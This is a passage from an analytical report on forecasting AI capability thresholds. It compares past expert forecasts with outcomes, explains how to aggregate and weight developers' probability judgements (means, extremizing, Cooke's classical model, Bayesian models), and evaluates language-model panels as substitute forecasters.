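This was partly due to differences in what people knew. Anthropic had already polled its staff about Mythos Preview in March. Some developers had used the model for weeks and could have guessed fairly well the result that the panel was asked to predict.

Some forecasters did not underestimate progress. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, helped score the 421 responses. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

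| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue, predicting a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the true figure was $30.4 billion. Technical enthusiasts can therefore forecast next year's test scores with little average bias and still misjudge what those scores will lead to.

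### Forecasts of threshold crossings

The same survey also collected a rarer kind of forecast, about a company's own capability thresholds. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of several areas during 2025. The median answers were 60% for hacking, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised the level in all three areas.

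These forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents lacked skill. Many respondents explained their weapons forecast by arguing that a model was unlikely to help an expert invent a new kind of threat. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and respondents underestimated the models' ability to do this. Some also thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to admit a higher level.

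Biology specialists made a larger error. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked experts when AI would reach a particular level of ability relevant to biological risk. Most said no earlier than 2030, but models had already reached it in early 2025. The experts had in effect set p, the chance that models had already crossed the threshold, close to zero, and correcting their dates by a constant factor would not have helped. An organiser should therefore test existing models before asking when a future one will cross the threshold.

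The most striking recent miss came from people who study the pace of AI research full time. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of when AI will automate that research, updated its model in August 2026. Even the most aggressive version, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave a chance of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. After METR published its November assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, accepted that 1.7 was about right. (This is AI's share, on a logarithmic scale, of the doubling that METR had estimated.)

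Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Everyone on the team now expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The team could not confidently explain why its model had been wrong.

The model may not have been wrong, though. The team had seen an estimate of the acceleration, and METR would not have been surprised by a total as low as 1.3, of which AI's share would be about 1.2. METR also relied on evidence from Anthropic that outsiders cannot check. A forecaster who gives an outcome less than a 4% chance should ask whether the measurement could be wrong before fully accepting it.

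### Do insiders forecast better?

No published study compares the accuracy of developer staff and outsiders on the same questions. The nearest comparison is between specialists and superforecasters. Across all resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialists appeared more accurate on the AI questions because they expected more progress than superforecasters did, and progress was fast.

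Experts in other fields were also less accurate than superforecasters because they expected more progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts predicted a 2024 price of $3.50 per kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to be capturing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

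Experts' errors about other technologies have also gone in both directions. Tichy (2004) found that the top specialists in a field tended to be over-optimistic about it, while Meng and colleagues (2021) found that experts had underestimated progress in reducing the costs of energy technologies. Forecasters therefore cannot take a single correction from other technologies and apply it to AI.

It is also unclear whether industry employees are more bullish. In the first three surveys of the institute's expert panel, only 32 of 408 comparisons between economists, computer scientists, industry professionals and policy specialists showed a significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the industry average could be close to the other groups' even if developer staff differ from them.

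Specialists and superforecasters do disagree about automated research, and forecasts on that subject matter most for the thresholds in question. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study from August 2025 in which eight experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would triple in pace over some two-year period before 2029. Ten superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that level. A developer with an unreleased model might know more about that than either group.

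Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. This is another reason to choose seed questions that closely resemble the threshold.

### Overstating the present and underestimating the future

Programmers overstated how much AI was helping them in 2025, while experts underestimated what it would soon be able to do. The same person can make both errors, because the first is about how useful AI is today and the second is about how fast it improves.

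The median respondent to the METR survey put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. By these estimates, the multiplier grew by 54% in the first year and would grow by only 25% in the second. If it grew by 54% again, it would reach about 3.1 in March 2027.

Suppose that a threshold corresponds to a fivefold gain, and that a developer with these views overstates every current figure by half, roughly as the programmers did in 2025. She reports a twofold gain and expects it to grow by 25% a year, so she predicts a crossing in 4.1 years. The true gain is only 1.33-fold, but if it keeps growing by 54% a year, it reaches fivefold in 3.1 years. Her date is a year too late (her b is about +0.3) because her underestimate of growth outweighs her overestimate of how much AI already helps her.

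With slightly different numbers, her errors would cancel or make her predicted date too early. If she expected growth of 54% a year, she would predict a crossing in 2.1 years and her b would be −0.4. An organiser should therefore ask separately about the present level and the rate of growth, and correct each answer using past errors in estimating that quantity. Lowering a developer's forecast of future AI because she overstates her current productivity would be a mistake.

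Forecast accuracy also depends on the kind of task. Test questions have clear answers, and companies train their models to do well on them. Programmers also spend time understanding old code, checking the model's output and waiting for reviewers. Models can therefore beat expectations on tests while helping people less than those people think.

### What values of b and k could these records justify?

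The records on dates do not establish whether b is positive or negative. Amodei's forecast about code implies a value of about −0.7 to −1.1, and OpenAI's goal implies zero if we trust the company's verdict. Experts' forecasts of test scores mostly imply positive values, because models reached the scores sooner than the experts expected. A forecaster with no record for a particular developer could reasonably centre b on zero with a standard deviation, τ, of 0.7, which makes errors of a factor of two in either direction unremarkable.

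Better evidence for a k above 1 comes from research that Falconer and colleagues cite, in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the truth. On a bell curve, the middle 95% extends 1.96 standard deviations each way and the middle 65% extends 0.93, so those experts' errors were about 2.1 times as large as their intervals implied.

The AI Futures Project's miss fits a similar value of k. If its forecast was roughly a bell curve with 4% of the probability above 1.7, doubling the spread would have raised that to 19%, so the outcome is nearly five times as likely if k is 2 as if k is 1. But a forecast centred too low would explain the miss equally well, and people are more likely to write about a dramatic miss than about a forecast that came true.

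Amodei's forecast shows how hard it is to estimate k from a public statement. Greenblatt reads it as a median of 4.5 months with a 65% chance within six. That implies a wide spread, so a true wait of 9 to 15 months is only 0.9 to 1.6 standard deviations from the median. If "three to six months" was instead Amodei's 10–90% range, the same wait is 2.6 to 4.5 standard deviations away. He could have been fairly well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on what he meant by the phrase.

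A k of 2 is a sensible starting value, with 1 and 3 as alternatives. In the running example the forecaster's prior median is 4 years and a developer says 2, with a 10–90% range of 1 to 4 years. With k at 2, these are the results:

| Assumption about bias | Posterior median |
|---|---|
| She typically names half the true wait (b = −0.7) | 4.0 years |
| No bias (b = 0) | 3.1 years |
| She typically names double the true wait (b = +0.7) | 2.4 years |
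| Unknown (b centred on 0, with τ = 0.7) | 3.3 years |

If the forecaster treats the bias as unknown, the 10–90% range runs from 1.4 to 7.9 years. Asking sixteen colleagues who share that bias, and whose other errors have a correlation of 0.5, moves the median only to 3.1 years and the range to 1.4–7.0. The chance of crossing the threshold within a year stays close to the forecaster's initial 4%, so a company that adds safeguards when that chance reaches 2% would add them with or without asking its staff.

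## Do the statistical models beat a simple average or median?

Suppose all sixteen developers give the same forecast, with a median of 2 years and a 10% chance that AI crosses the threshold within one year. A simple average returns that forecast unchanged. The Bayesian model, with a prior median of 4 years, b = −0.3, k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, gives a median of 3.3 years and a 1.7% chance within one year. A company that adds safeguards when the one-year chance reaches 2% would add them if it used the average but not if it used the model.

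Nobody has published a comparison of statistical models with a simple average or median using AI developers' judgements. The evidence comes from panels of engineers, scientists and political forecasters whose answers organisers could check.

### What the simple rules assume

The mean of the probabilities makes sense if one of the developers is right and nobody knows which. But it barely changes when a small probability gets much smaller. In an example from Adamczewski, two people say 1% and 10%, and the mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the mean only falls to 5.05%.

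The geometric mean of odds responds much more than a simple average to probabilities near 0 or 1. The organiser converts each person's probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of people, and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of their product is about 1/30, which is a probability of 3.2%. This method is the same as averaging the log-odds, and anyone who uses it is assuming that people's log-odds scatter evenly around the right answer.

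The median ignores how far the extreme answers are from the rest. That helps if extreme answers are usually mistakes, but hurts if they come from the few people who have noticed something important. The last column of this table uses the sixteen developers from an earlier example, of whom twelve said 5% and four said 60%.

| Rule | 1% and 10% | 0.1% and 10% | Twelve at 5%, four at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
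| Mean | 5.5% | 5.05% | 19% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.05% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.0% | 11% |

If the company adds safeguards at 2%, the choice of rule determines whether it adds them in the middle column. The geometric mean is better only if the person who said 0.1% can tell such a small chance from 1%, and Adamczewski warns that extreme forecasts may be overconfident. A single answer of 0% also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. When missing a threshold would have very serious consequences, the arithmetic mean is the safer default.

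### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

When developers give whole distributions over dates, the organiser can average their probabilities at each date or their dates at each probability. The second method is called quantile averaging.

Suppose one developer's 90% range is 1 to 2 years and another's is 10 to 20 years. Averaging their quantiles on a logarithmic scale gives a range of 3.2 to 6.3 years, which both thought very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps two separate peaks, each with half of the probability. Averaging quantiles therefore treats the disagreement as noise that should cancel out, while averaging probabilities treats it as uncertainty about who is right.

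Quantile averaging, which some statisticians have recommended, did badly in the data from 33 expert panels that Colson and Cooke (2017) collected in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. By a statistical test at the 5% level, the averaged quantiles were miscalibrated in 18 of the panels, while the plain average of probabilities was miscalibrated in only one.

### How the median changed the AI Impacts forecast

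AI Impacts averaged its survey respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski tried the median instead on six milestones, from driving a truck to automating every occupation. Each time, the median was below the mean in the early years and above it in the later ones, because skewed answers pull the mean up at first and down later.

His preferred forecast also combines the questions about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight:

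| Pooled forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row changes several things at once, but comparing the first two rows shows the effect of using the median. Averaging the forecasts gives a chance of about 35% by 2048 and 65% by 2110, while taking the median gives 20% and above 80%. His switch to different fitted curves, described earlier, hardly affects this comparison.

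He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same result whether he pools years or probabilities. He could not use the geometric mean of odds because in nearly every year many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. He found that the plain mean was roughly equivalent to a geometric mean that treats every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%.

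A company deciding about the next twelve months usually uses the early part of the curve, where the median is more reassuring than the mean. It should at least report the mean as well.

### When to push the average outwards

An average always lies between the lowest and highest answers, so it can be too cautious when people know different things. Suppose two developers both start from a 50% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. One watches it complete long coding projects and the other watches it design experiments. Each observation is four times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold than if it hasn't, so both developers say 80%. Someone who had seen both would multiply the likelihood ratios, get odds of 16 to 1 and say 94%.

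Extremizing corrects for this by moving a pooled probability p away from 50%:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This multiplies the log-odds by a. If p is 80% and a is 2, the result is 94%, which is correct in this example. If both developers had watched the same demonstration, the second developer's 80% would add no information, and a should be 1.

In the log-odds model from earlier sections, the right a for a geometric mean of odds is κ times the effective number of experts, provided the developers are unbiased and the baseline is 50%. For sixteen calibrated developers with ρ at 0.2, a is 4. If ρ and κ are both 0.5, a is 0.94, so the forecaster should leave the average almost unchanged. Using 4 in that case would turn an average of 80% into 99.6%, when the right answer is 79%.

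The formula can also move the forecast in the wrong direction, because it pushes forecasts away from 50%. Suppose the baseline is 10%, and two developers with separate evidence both say 30%. Each has found evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 62%, but the standard formula with a = 2 gives 16%. Thresholds often have baselines far below 50%, so the forecaster should push away from the baseline instead.

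An aggregator can use resolved questions to estimate how far to extremize. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, used 166 questions about world politics and more than 2,300 forecasters. They grouped the forecasters by self-rated expertise and assumed that each group reports the right log-odds multiplied by a constant. A constant of 0.5 means that the group is underconfident and the aggregator should double its log-odds, which is the same as extremizing with a = 2. They then chose the overall scale that scored best on the resolved questions, and report that the combined forecasts were also well calibrated on other questions.

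Every question in that project had at least 212 forecasters, and the model assumes that their random errors are independent. Even with that much data, Satopää et al. did not estimate a separate constant for each person, partly because most people gave only one forecast per question. Sixteen colleagues with a few resolved questions provide far less data.

In 2021 Satopää and other colleagues published a model that divides forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome). The model helps explain when extremizing works, because extremizing recovers information divided among people but also multiplies any bias or noise left in the average. Developers who work together and see the same results every day have less separate information to recover, and averaging removes less of their noise because they share it. Both are reasons to use a smaller value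 of a for developers than for a large, varied crowd.

### How Cooke's classical model weights experts

Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s to give more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

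After N questions, the organiser compares s_k, the fraction of true answers that fell in bin k, with p_k, the probability of that bin:

T = 2N × Σ s_k × ln(s_k / p_k)

T is zero if the fractions match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

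Suppose a developer answers ten seed questions. Eight true answers fall inside her 90% ranges, four below her medians and four above. Of the other two, one falls below her range and one above. Her T is 0.89 and her calibration score is 0.83. A colleague gives narrower ranges, and only four true answers fall inside them, with three below and three above. His T is 15.0 and his calibration score is 0.0018.

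The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over a range that covers everyone's answers and the truth. Each expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

and is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. In the example, even if the colleague's information score is twice the developer's and the cut-off doesn't exclude him, he gets only 0.4% of the weight. The combined forecast is then a weighted mean of the experts' probabilities.

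Strict calibration scoring excludes many experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 panels were statistically accurate. Wilson and colleagues point out that the method often gives all the weight to one person. At an AI company, the forecast would then depend on a single employee, including her motives and blind spots.

### Does weighting by performance work?

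The classical model beat equal weights in 32 of 33 panels when tested on the same seed questions that set its weights. This is a weak test, because the weights were fitted to those answers. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each panel's seed questions, tested them on the other 20% and repeated this for every possible split. The classical model beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 panels, and the classical model did better in 42 of them.

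Performance weights won because they produced narrower forecasts. On the questions held back for testing, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated expert. The overall score multiplies calibration by information, so a forecast can lose some calibration and still win by being more concentrated. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but it is less suitable for a company worried about a small chance of crossing a threshold early, because a narrower forecast can leave that possibility out.

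*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that an earlier comparison assessed the classical model using the same formula that set its weights, which may have favoured the model.

Other measures give the classical model some support. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues in which the model's median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. But those predictions came from repeatedly splitting 62 studies, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

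Cooke and colleagues also compared point forecasts. Averaging the experts' medians produced a typical error 1.65 times as large as using performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as taking an equal-weight average of the experts' full distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for distributions and averaging the probabilities. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

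In one of their questions, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. A few high guesses can greatly raise an average of medians, so some of the gain might also come from averaging on a logarithmic scale.

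### The dispute over leaving out one question

Some earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, used the rest to set the weights, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and colleagues later applied the same approach to more studies in two analyses. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in the first and none in the second.

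Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert appears better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst tests it on the missing tail. If the analyst removes a head instead, the combined forecast gives heads only a 32% chance and is tested on the missing head.

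The reply is right about the test, but the example also shows a weakness of performance weights. If the coin is fair and the analyst tests the four-to-one weights on a new toss, those weights will do better than equal weights half the time and worse the other half. The gains will be smaller than the losses on a logarithmic score, so equal weights will be better on average. Ten seed questions can easily make one of two equally good developers look several times better than the other.

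Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were only luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel many times. If no expert was consistently better than the others, performance should have varied about as much in the shuffled panels as in the real ones. It varied much more in the real panels, so some experts were consistently better. But those experts answered similar questions in a single study, so their skill may not carry over to a different kind of question.

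Seniority is a poor substitute for a forecasting record. According to Cooke's article in Resources, how well experts forecast does not correlate with their citations or status.

### Bayesian models on past panels

*A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (Hartley and French, 2020) proposes an alternative to methods such as Cooke's. Like the model in the earlier sections, this method treats experts' quantiles as data and adjusts for their overconfidence.

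Wilson and colleagues tested their own Bayesian model, which needs no seed questions, on 45 panels from the Delft database. They used the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecast for putting a high probability density on the true value. They estimated a 99.9% probability that their model was better on average than equal weights, and a 66% probability that it was better on average than the classical model.

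For one of those panels, on erosion in dams, they also give the individual scores. Their model put about 2.8 times as much density on the true answers as the equal-weight average did, as a geometric mean over eleven questions. The equal-weight average put almost three times as much density on them as the best of the eleven experts did. So a company that cannot decide which expert to trust has good reason to average everyone's distributions instead of picking one.

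The 66% result is weak evidence on whether a Bayesian model is better than Cooke's. Wilson and colleagues tested Cooke's classical model by leaving out one question at a time, a method Cooke considers biased. They also did not group the experts, and they think their own model could do better with grouping. The comparison with equal weights gives a much clearer result, and it is based on a score that neither method used to set its weights.

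However, that model cannot correct a shared bias, and its Delft tests used a prior spread evenly over the plausible range. The Bayesian forecast of 3.3 years at the start of this section depends heavily on a prior of 4 years and an assumed bias, so success in the Delft tests is not evidence for those numbers.

Organisers can also weight people without seed questions. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tried weights based on people's reasoning, prior knowledge, willingness to change their minds and other traits. On three datasets, most of the methods beat the simple mean and median, but most were very similar in accuracy. This suggests that the exact formula matters less than collecting good answers.

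### Seed questions for AI developers

A good seed question has an answer that the developer does not know, cannot influence and will learn soon. An AI company could choose from several kinds:

| Question | Answer due | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next model score on an internal benchmark? | Weeks | Tests are tidier than jobs |
| How long will engineers take to finish a set of tasks with the model? | Weeks | Measures present usefulness |
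| How many real faults will the model diagnose without help this month? | One month | Staff may choose easy faults |
| Will reviewers accept its work on a three-month research project? | Three months | Costly, so there will be few |

Benchmark questions are the easiest to collect, but one new model's results on different benchmarks are not independent. If the model is unexpectedly good, it will probably beat expectations on most of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that such dependence can make well-calibrated experts look badly calibrated. In simulations with related questions, the usual test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

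Calleo's formula gives an effective number of seed questions, much like the effective number of experts. If the correlation between every pair of benchmark results, relative to a developer's forecasts, is 0.5, ten results carry about as much information about her calibration as 3.5 independent ones. Each added benchmark helps less, and if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions carries no more information than about 15 independent ones. An organiser should therefore spread the questions over several models, teams and kinds of work.

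The same problem affects weights. When Calleo allowed for moderate dependence in 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. A developer could gain a large weight just because she was optimistic in the month when one model did well.

The organiser can partly test whether skill carries over to thresholds by setting weights from the benchmark questions and checking whether the weighted forecast beats the plain mean on the questions about real work. If it doesn't, she has little reason to use those weights for a threshold, which resembles a benchmark even less than those questions do. A better weighted forecast would strengthen the case for using the weights but not settle it, because a threshold may depend on judgements about cost, quality and better tools that none of the seed questions covers.

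### Can language models stand in for the experts?

A company could also ask a panel of language models, which answer in minutes and can work through many seed questions without fatigue. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gave each model five expert roles, such as malware analyst and threat-intelligence specialist. In the full procedure, a model acting as mediator summarises the first answers, and each "expert" then revises its own.

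Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels in a single round on questions with known answers. The panels saw how AI agents had performed on three cybersecurity benchmarks and predicted a missing success rate. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for the mean of the other agents' scores. Much of the panels' accuracy came from knowing which agent they were judging, since their predictions became almost useless when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks.

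Two panels of human experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with the help of AI models of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5 points, while the two panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement between GPT-5.1 and the experts does not show that either is right, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

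These results are weakest for the forecasts a company would need most. On one benchmark, the largest errors occurred when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and threshold questions are usually about a model like that. The language models also disagreed more with human experts about distant dates. For example, their median estimate of how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human panel.

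The "experts'" stated uncertainty was also unreliable. Their plausible ranges contained the true success rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Five roles played by one model are also far from independent, so a forecaster who counted them as five experts would be far too confident. In a ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after the roles had seen the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same role on two different models still differed by 4.4 points.

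The panels did reveal a flaw in the ransomware question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000, and the question was meant to be about the size of a payment if one was made. Four of the five "experts" in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made the condition explicit, the problem disappeared. A company could use language models to find ambiguous wording before it asks its staff. It should not count the models' answers as extra votes on the threshold, especially if they are closely related to the model the company is assessing.

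### Choosing a method for the data available

If a company's developers have no track record as forecasters, it should average their probabilities with equal weights, publish the median and the individual answers alongside the mean, and avoid extremizing. A forecaster with a well-supported prior can also run the Bayesian model for several values of b, k and ρ. If the mean and the Bayesian forecasts fall on different sides of the probability at which the company would add safeguards, the disagreement comes from untested assumptions. The company should then add the safeguards unless it can defend the assumptions that make them unnecessary.

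A record of perhaps ten to thirty resolved questions is enough to look for large errors that the whole group shares. If the truth keeps falling outside people's ranges, the organiser can widen everyone's ranges by the same factor. She can also correct a shared bias if it appears on several models. But this is too few questions to give each developer an individual weight, because a few lucky answers could determine the weights.

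With a hundred or more scored forecasts, spread over many models and kinds of work, the organiser can estimate individual weights, correlations and how far to extremize. She should fit these to the older questions and test them on the newer ones, using a proper scoring rule that she didn't use to set the weights. A company that asked two questions a week would have a hundred answers within a year. By then its staff, models and tools would have changed, so she would have to keep checking whether the weights still beat the plain mean.
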